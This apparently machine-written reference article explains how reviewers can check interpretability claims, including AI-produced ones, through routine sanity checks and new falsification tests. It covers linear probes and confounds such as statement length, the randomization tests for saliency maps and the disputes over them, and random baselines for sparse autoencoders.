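# Routine sanity checks and new falsification tests in reviewing AI-produced interpretability research

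## What a routine check and a new falsification test are

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Developers design the training process but not the inner workings it produces, so researchers try to work these out afterwards by looking for internal signals that track a concept and for the steps that lead from an input to an output. They do this partly for safety, since understanding a model's internals could let people watch for dangerous behaviour that its answers alone might not reveal.

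Many such explanations have turned out to be wrong. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list interpretations that failed sanity checks and convincing ones that later proved false. They add that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Machines now do part of interpretability research. The same review describes language models that write descriptions of a network's parts, and algorithms that search for the parts involved in a task. Research agents, which are language models that use tools to plan, run and write up experiments, do more of it, and someone has to review what they produce.

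A reviewer can find some errors by running tests from an existing list. Other errors are found only after someone comes up with a failure hypothesis, which is a specific way the result could look right while the claim drawn from it is false. A computer can easily run a list of tests, so the number of errors a list can catch matters for reviewing AI-produced research.

### Activations, probes and interventions

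A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Most interpretability methods start from activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In the procedure that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, the researcher runs a trained model on texts labeled for some property, such as the part of speech of each word, and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations and scores it on examples it did not see in training. A high score means that the activations contain information that predicts the property, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov cites experiments that removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing a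 property with a high probe score did not always hurt the model's performance much.

A probe's score also means little without something to compare it with. A baseline is a simpler or deliberately uninformative method that a result must beat. Researchers have used baselines such as always guessing the most common label, or running the same probe on a network with random weights. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal the level of thinking that a question demands, on a six-level scale from education research. Guessing gives 16.7%, but a classifier given only the wording of the questions, and no information from the model, reached 73%. A probe on that dataset therefore has to beat 73% before its score is evidence about the model.

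Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find properties that no one chose in advance. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. It relies on the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, which can work if only a few concepts are present at once. One half of the autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and training pushes most of these strengths to zero. The other half adds up the remaining features to approximate the original activation. The approximation can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 left the model performing like one trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which is also unreliable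 because arbitrary directions often yield plausible names too.

A causal intervention changes a value inside a model and measures the effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". The researcher replaces one of its activations with the activation from the same place in a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something the choice of country depends on. The intervention reveals nothing about what the two prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a city. It does give evidence about whether the model uses the information in the activation, which a probe's score does not settle.

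### How the checks are sorted

The rule that follows is this reference's own and comes from no published source. It sorts a check by the answers to three questions, as of the date on which someone ran the check:

1. Had anyone already published the procedure for this kind of method?
2. Did choosing it require a hypothesis about why this particular method might fail?
3. Could a reviewer set pass and fail without that hypothesis?

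| Label | Published for this kind of method | Choice required a failure hypothesis | Pass and fail settable without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adapted check | Only for another kind of method | No | Usually, after some translation |
| New falsification test | No | Yes | No |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a check of the routine sort. The reviewer applies an interpretability method to the real network and scores how well the resulting explanation fits. The reviewer then repeats this on *B* copies of the network with randomized weights and computes

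p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random computation rarely yields an explanation that good. The calculation is the same whether or not the reviewer suspects a problem with the method. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) proposes a similar default check for data analysis by AI agents. It shuffles the values of every variable independently, which destroys all relationships in the data, and tests whether the agent's conclusions on the real data differ from those on the shuffled data. The check still requires some judgment, since fewer datasets passed when the researchers required a variable to explain more than 1% of the variance instead of more than 0%.

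An adapted check would be a randomization test written for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's output, and later run on sparse autoencoders. A new falsification test might add a distractor feature to the data, meaning a property unrelated to the target that the reviewer suspects the method will pick up instead.

When the answers do not match any row of the table, the label depends on whether the check needs a hypothesis. This is because an automated pipeline cannot choose a check unprompted if someone first has to suspect something.

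A new test becomes routine once its inventor has published it and others can apply it as written, so whether a test counts as new or routine depends on the date. The control task for probes is an example. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang suspected that a probe might memorize its training data, in which case its score would reflect the probe more than the model. They trained probes on random labels, which a probe can fit only by memorizing, and defined *selectivity* as the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity. The control task was new in 2019 and is now routine for properties of single words. Belinkov found it less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences, so a reviewer who used it for those would be running an adapted check.

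Philosophers of science have long distinguished conceiving a hypothesis from testing it. Karl Popper held that only the testing is open to logical analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts. Many later philosophers argue that conceiving a hypothesis is also a reasoned process that rules of thumb can guide, though they offer no mechanical procedure for it.

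### An invented example: the probe that read length

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents whether a statement is true. She trains a probe on activations from true and false statements and tests it on 200 held-out statements, half of them true. The probe gets 124 right, or 62%. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is about 3.4 standard errors above chance.

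She then runs the routine check. She shuffles the true and false labels at random, retrains the probe, scores it against the shuffled labels, and repeats this a thousand times. The scores centre on 50%, and about 95% of them fall between 43% and 57%. None reaches 62%, so the formula above, with shuffles in place of random networks, gives a p of about 0.001. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, described this test for classifiers in general and noted its extensive use in computational biology, so it has been available for as long as people have probed language models.

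However, the probe has only learned to call long statements true. In her dataset, 62 of the 100 true statements are longer than 60 characters, compared with 38 of the 100 false ones. A rule that calls every statement over 60 characters true classifies 62 true statements and 62 false statements correctly, which is 62% accuracy.

Shuffling could not expose this, because an unrestricted shuffle breaks the labels' link to length as well as their link to the activations. The comparison rules out chance and shows that the real labels are related to something in the activations, which in this case is length.

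Published work sometimes concludes more from a shuffled-label check than the check supports. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Shuffled labels gave 0.488 on average and real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770. The paper concludes: "The probe is reading the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states." The shuffle doesn't rule out spurious structure, because a probe reading structure that correlates with the labels would also fall to chance when the labels are shuffled. The paper's tests under changed register, specialty and corpus address this question more directly. *Examining Social Attribution in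 LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check the association between label and activation, and a separate classifier on short character sequences from the text to measure how much the surface wording predicts.

To find the fault, the researcher in the example has to suspect that the true statements are longer and that the probe is detecting length. Once she has this failure hypothesis, the tests are easy. She can keep 38 statements from each combination of long or short with true or false, which leaves 152, and the length rule scores exactly 50% on these. Or she can shuffle the labels separately within the long statements and within the short ones. Long statements remain 62% true, the retrained probes still score near 62%, and the original result no longer stands out from theirs.

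Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) worked out this restricted shuffle in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*. They trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. The patients were generally older than the healthy participants, and age affects how people walk. When the researchers shuffled labels only within groups of the same sex and age band, the classifiers still scored around 0.7 on the AUROC scale, where a free shuffle gives 0.5. Correcting for this confounding reduced the classifiers' original score from more than 0.81 to an estimated 0.66. The method handles only confounders that someone has identified and recorded, and it can miss part of their effect. When the researchers split age into just two bands, the test picked up much less of the confounding. Although the procedure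 is already published, applying it requires a failure hypothesis that specifies which confounder to test.

A generic baseline might have exposed the problem without a new falsification test. Several studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes can decode a good deal from networks with random weights. Such a network may well still encode the length of its input, in which case a probe on it would also score near 62%. The researcher would then know that training had contributed nothing to her result, though not why. The same baseline would wrongly reassure her if only a trained network computed the confounding property.

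By 2026, checking whether length explains a text probe's results was routine. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small language model for word categories, compares its probe with a baseline that includes the character length of each token, and it shuffles labels within bins matched for length and other surface properties. Probes sometimes pass a length check. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) trained probes to read the number of propositions in a sentence from sentence embeddings, which are activations that stand for a whole sentence. Token count alone correlated with the right answer at 0.810, better than two of the three probes. With length controlled, the probes still correlated with it at 0.40 to 0.49, while the older rule-based measures fell to zero or below.

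Matching for length can also leave another confound in place. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts came from benchmarks and had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat prompts that represented ordinary use. She resampled the chat prompts until the lengths matched, with 1,076 prompts on each side. The probe still labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts and none of the chat prompts as tests. She then had a language model rewrite chat prompts into benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewrites as tests. Rewrites in a formal tone without the template had almost no effect. Training on data in which format and purpose varied independently reduced the error on the rewritten prompts to 7.2%. The experiments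 cover only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the sorting rule, matching for length was a routine check, and rewriting the chat prompts into benchmark formats was a new test, which someone had to conceive after the length check had passed.

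## How the randomization test for saliency maps was invented

An earlier example of a new test that became routine is the randomization test for saliency maps in image classification. In a saliency map, the brightness of each pixel represents how much that pixel of the input image contributed to the classifier's answer. If a network labels a photograph "junco", a useful map highlights whatever led to that label, which may be the bird's head or the twig it sits on.

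The simplest saliency method computes a gradient. If S(x) is the score the network gives a class for image x, the map is ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers proposed refinements that produced cleaner pictures. They could not check these pictures against a correct answer, because nobody knows which pixels drove an ordinary classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal had often guided the proposals.

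Adebayo and colleagues hypothesized that a saliency map can look right without depending on anything the network has learned. A viewer who knows that the picture shows a bird expects the bird to stand out, and any procedure that draws outlines will meet that expectation. The team compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. For some saliency methods, the two looked strikingly similar.

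### The two procedures

Both of their tests change something that a faithful map ought to depend on, then measure whether the map changes too.

In the model parameter randomization test, the researcher computes a map on the trained network, computes it again for the same image on a copy with random weights, and compares the two. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several ways:

- **All at once.** Every weight in the network gets a fresh random value.
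- **In cascade.** The researcher randomizes the output layer, then the output layer and the one below it, and so on down to the layer that receives the image. Each stage yields a new map to compare with the original.
- **One layer alone.** The researcher randomizes a single layer, keeps the rest as trained, and repeats this for each layer. This shows which layers the map depends on.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its top five predictions included the right label for 93.9% of test images. The researchers applied the cascading randomization to it in 17 stages. They also ran the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

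In the data randomization test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 may carry the label 7, and trains a second network of the same design on the shuffled set. Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorizing, since they did no better than guessing on new images. If their saliency maps match those from the network trained on the true labels, the saliency method cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels. In the paper's example, a map that stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random has not explained how scans relate to diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues had trained networks on random labels in 2017 to show that networks can fit them, and Adebayo and colleagues credit that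 work as the inspiration for their test.

### Which methods passed

The researchers compared maps with four measures. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how well two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by value. One used signed values, where a pixel can count for or against a class, and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, using the mean, variance and covariance of the pixels. The fourth was the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the scales, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

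| Method | How it makes the map | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Pass |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average gradients | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Depends on the measure |
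| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative entries to zero on the way back through the network | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Fail |

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change during the cascading randomization, however much of the network the researchers had randomized. In one demonstration, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a copy of it with completely random weights.

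The bird was still recognizable in the integrated gradients maps after several stages of the cascade, and the measures that ignore sign or compare visual structure stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the data randomization test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit, so a viewer without the original for comparison would have found them plausible.

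### Why a method that draws edges fails

An edge detector computes its output from the image alone, so its maps stay identical at every stage of the cascade as random weights replace the trained ones. The maps look convincing because objects have edges and viewers infer the rest.

Saliency methods do use the network, so it is less obvious why any of them should behave this way. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network small enough to analyze. It slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up what remains. The gradient at a pixel is then

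∂l/∂x(i,j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k,l), summed over the 3×3 neighbourhood (k and l each running from −1 to 1),

where *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's result was zero or more, and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region of the image the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every *a* is the same and so is every gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline therefore appears in the map whatever values w has, including random ones. The researchers suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

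Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can produce the same appearance in another way. MNIST digits are white on a black background whose pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. When the researchers multiplied a fixed input by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the input dominated the result.

### The test as a standard item

Researchers who proposed new saliency methods soon began to report the test routinely. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) has a "Sanity checks" appendix in which every method compared passes a full randomization test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports the cascade on 1,000 ImageNet images, where the correlation drops as more layers are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does the same for a newer type of network. A 2024 survey, *Gradient based Feature Attribution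 in Explainable AI*, gives the two tests their own section among its evaluation methods.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to networks that draw a box around each object they find. The researchers had to decide what a map should explain, and they made separate maps for the coordinates of the box. Using the same saliency method across detectors, they singled out one detector as failing. Whether a saliency method passes the test may therefore depend partly on the network it is applied to.

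### Disputes over the verdict

The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped devise integrated gradients, one of the methods under test. Their 2018 note answered an earlier paper by four of the researchers who wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It showed that integrated gradients passes the cascade if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the comparison both with and without signs, so its results for this method are mixed.

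Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit as well, because nothing else is there to highlight. The two maps then match even if the saliency method depends on the network. In causal terms the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the researcher tests it on. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

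Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x on network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case where all tasks are natural ones, such as naming the digit.

They then built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should attend to different things. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, they pasted two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on such pairs to a test accuracy of about 0.77. For this network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the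 espresso. For the random network and for one without the fine-tuning, they highlighted both pictures.

The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, and the 2018 paper had warned against relying on visual inspection. Inspection gives stronger evidence here, though, because the researchers designed the tasks and knew which object the map should mark. The experiments refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They do not make the method more useful for debugging an ordinary digit classifier, because its maps will still look much the same when the classifier's weights are random. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that does not depend on it. They worry that a condition both methods meet on a fair task may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

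The test's results also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. On images, only the version without the multiplication responded clearly to random weights, and its SSIM was about half that of the full version. On a sentiment classifier for text, both versions responded. The classifier takes in each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores across that list to get one score per word, which largely cancelled out the pattern carried over by the multiplication.

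Binder and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that noise passes. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned random noise would therefore score almost perfectly. The calibration in the 2018 paper already contained the fact, since noise had scored near zero there on all four measures, and near zero is also what a pass looks like. Gradients in networks of this kind have statistics that resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to being noisy.

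The second part of their argument concerns the cascade, which starts at the output and does not reach the lower layers until late. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map stays dark there while the upper layers are randomized. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that a group of small activations outweighs a group of large ones after the weights above them become random. For groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in activation, their formula gives about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized single layers in such a network, its class scores stayed correlated with the originals. A faithful map should then stay similar too, which would count against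 it in the test.

These arguments would explain a discrepancy that Binder and colleagues measured on three networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images, according to the 2022 preprint. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the layers, did substantially better on this test than the gradient methods, although they do worse under randomization. Five of the paper's six authors had helped invent LRP, and they concede that blurring is also flawed because it produces implausible images, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP or blurring.

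*Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity does not support that conclusion, since noise would also produce low similarity. *One Wave To Explain Them All* draws the narrower conclusion that its maps are sensitive to the model's parameters.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison, which removes much of the noise, and it randomizes from the bottom layer up. The gradient methods lost ground and guided backpropagation barely moved. The largest gap between methods narrowed only a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Efficient MPRT drops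 the comparison of maps. It computes the entropy ξ of each map's values, a measure of disorder, and scores the relative rise after the researcher has randomized the whole network:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

Under this version, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), the reverse of the 2018 order.

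The repairs improve the test only modestly. Hedström and colleagues scored the original test and both variants for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, in 16 combinations of network, dataset and saliency methods. One of the variants scored highest every time, though often by less than the spread between runs, and no score exceeded 0.74. In some settings even Efficient MPRT ranked an established method such as GradCAM below a random map.

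None of these critics rejects the principle that an explanation should change when the model does. Binder and colleagues would keep the similarity score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map, but stop using it to rank methods. The 2018 paper was also cautious, describing itself as a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But a yes-or-no test rules out few methods. The maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tried, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed.

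### Where the check falls under the sorting rule

The randomization test was a new falsification test in 2018. No one had published the procedure for saliency maps, and a high similarity counted as a failure only because Adebayo and colleagues suspected that maps might ignore the model. They had some precedent for this suspicion, citing theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel from the same year in which guided backpropagation appeared to partially recover the input image.

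Once the paper was out, others could run the test on a new saliency method for image classifiers without suspecting a problem, so it is a routine check there. On object detectors or text, it was an adapted check, at least for the first people to try it. The test is also easy to automate, since Hedström and colleagues released their variants in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations.

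A pipeline that ran the original cascade and ranked methods by the result would favour noisy maps and mark down faithful ones on networks with skip connections, and nothing in its output would reveal either error. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, found such errors by hypothesizing ways the test itself could fail. The remedies are only partly routine. Randomizing from the bottom up takes no special insight, but it does take insight to design a task in which a trained and an untrained network should look at different things, or to separate out what a skip connection preserves. Binder and colleagues say this last refinement must fit the individual architecture, so it gives up the universality of the original test.

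## Random baselines applied to sparse autoencoders

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. Researchers later asked a similar question about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which was whether an SAE's features would look any worse if the underlying language model were untrained. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to read individually, so researchers usually judge them by automatic scores. On some of the most common scores, SAEs trained on random networks came close to SAEs trained on trained networks.

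### How a language model scores a feature

To score an SAE's interpretability automatically, researchers collect the passages where a feature fires most strongly, meaning where the SAE gives it the highest values, and ask a language model to describe what makes it fire. A language model that cannot see the feature's values then uses the description to predict where the feature fires in other passages. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score. The SAE's interpretability score is the average over a sample of features.

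The prediction task has several forms. Bills and colleagues (2023) had the model guess how strongly the feature fires on each token (a word or piece of a word) and correlated the guesses with the real values, which takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues (2024) proposed two tasks that take less. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens.

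A description can score well and still be wrong. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature whose examples include names such as Kreber, Kregen and Kreikas. A language model described the feature as words starting with "Re" that often indicate "repetition, return, or renewal". This description had an AUROC of 0.961 out of a possible 1.

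### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared five versions of each. In the table, an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the network.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step-0 | Took the model's weights from before any training |
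| Re-randomized, with embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a fresh random embedding at every occurrence |

For each version, they trained SAEs at several layers on activations from 100 million tokens of text. They sampled 100 features per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the descriptions. On the largest of these models, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores were similar. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomized models' activations about as well as the trained model's, and usually much better than the control's. Using ten times as much training text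 or other dictionary sizes did not change the pattern. Model size had more effect, since the random versions scored relatively low on the smallest model and their gap with the trained model narrowed as the models grew.

The interpretability score was also a poor guide to the quality of the SAE. The researchers trained an SAE on a model with a billion weights, using a very small dictionary and letting only four features fire at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability score was similar.

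A random network can have describable features because text is already sparse, in the sense that any one word is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of mostly zeros that records which concepts are present, and D holds one direction per concept. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

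If an input is Dz, where z is sparse, multiplying it by W gives (WD)z. This has the same sparse z with new directions WD, and an SAE can look for those directions whether W is trained or random. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether their result comes more from random networks preserving sparsity or adding it.

### Features that fire on one token

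One measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which it fired most strongly, summed its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is near zero for a feature that fires on a single token and higher for one that fires on many.

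The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The example features shown from random networks fire on words such as "small", "tasks" and "papers", which are easy to describe and predict, while a feature from the middle of the trained model fires on phrases about economic development. Entropy is not enough by itself, because the noise control's features also had high entropy even though their descriptions failed. Only the trained model had features that both fired on many tokens and matched their descriptions.

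Researchers also often put the SAE's reconstruction back into the language model and check how much worse the model predicts text. A difference in this measure between the trained and random models is not evidence about the features, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They call for routine randomized baselines and for measures of how abstract a feature is.

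### An earlier check that passed

The paper first circulated in early 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, some participants objected that the evaluation was at fault. One offered to "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse in quality. Another argued that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to score, which is consistent with the entropy result. The ICLR conference published the paper in 2026 under a new title that attributes the problem to the metrics.

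Participants also pointed out that the check was not new for SAEs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE had many single-token features, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations richer structure than the text alone. Heap and colleagues add that the automatic scores in that study differed between the trained and random models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that board games differ from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

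The 2023 result was correct for a one-layer model, but it did not carry over to the automatic scores on larger ones.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, left the language model as trained and randomized part of the SAE. Each of their three baselines fixes or restricts either the encoder, the half that computes feature strengths, or the decoder, the half that holds the feature directions:

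- In the Frozen Decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine when a feature fires are random and never change. The firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction starts random and may move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

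They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. Besides reconstruction and automatic interpretability, they measured sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing takes the one feature that best separates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how well it classifies examples. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A clean edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers to other questions about Paris.

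The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a common SAE design that keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
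| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. "Match" is too strong. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline achieved all three. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7. In the paper's significance tests over three training runs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

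The strongest baseline, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, is less random than its name suggests. It keeps each decoder vector at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting vector. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a similarity of typically about 0.02, but training can raise this to 0.6 within the constraint, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the decoder cannot align with real features because the chance of any given direction lying within 0.8 similarity of one of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which leaves the baseline room to learn a good deal. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, causal editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. This result supports their case better than the one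 at 0.8.

The causal editing score has a more basic weakness, because an edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5. The score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, a Frozen Decoder reconstructed nothing (an explained variance of 0.000) and classified at chance in the probing test, but it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score therefore hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one at that layer.

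Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it, use several random seeds, and interpret the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric instead of giving one overall pass or fail.

### Data with known features

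All these scores are proxies, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. For each true feature **f**, they measured recovery as

recovery(f) = the highest cosine similarity between f and any of the SAE's decoder vectors.

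In the more realistic version, some features fired far more often than others. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. The rarest features fired about once in 300,000 samples, so part of this failure is unsurprising.

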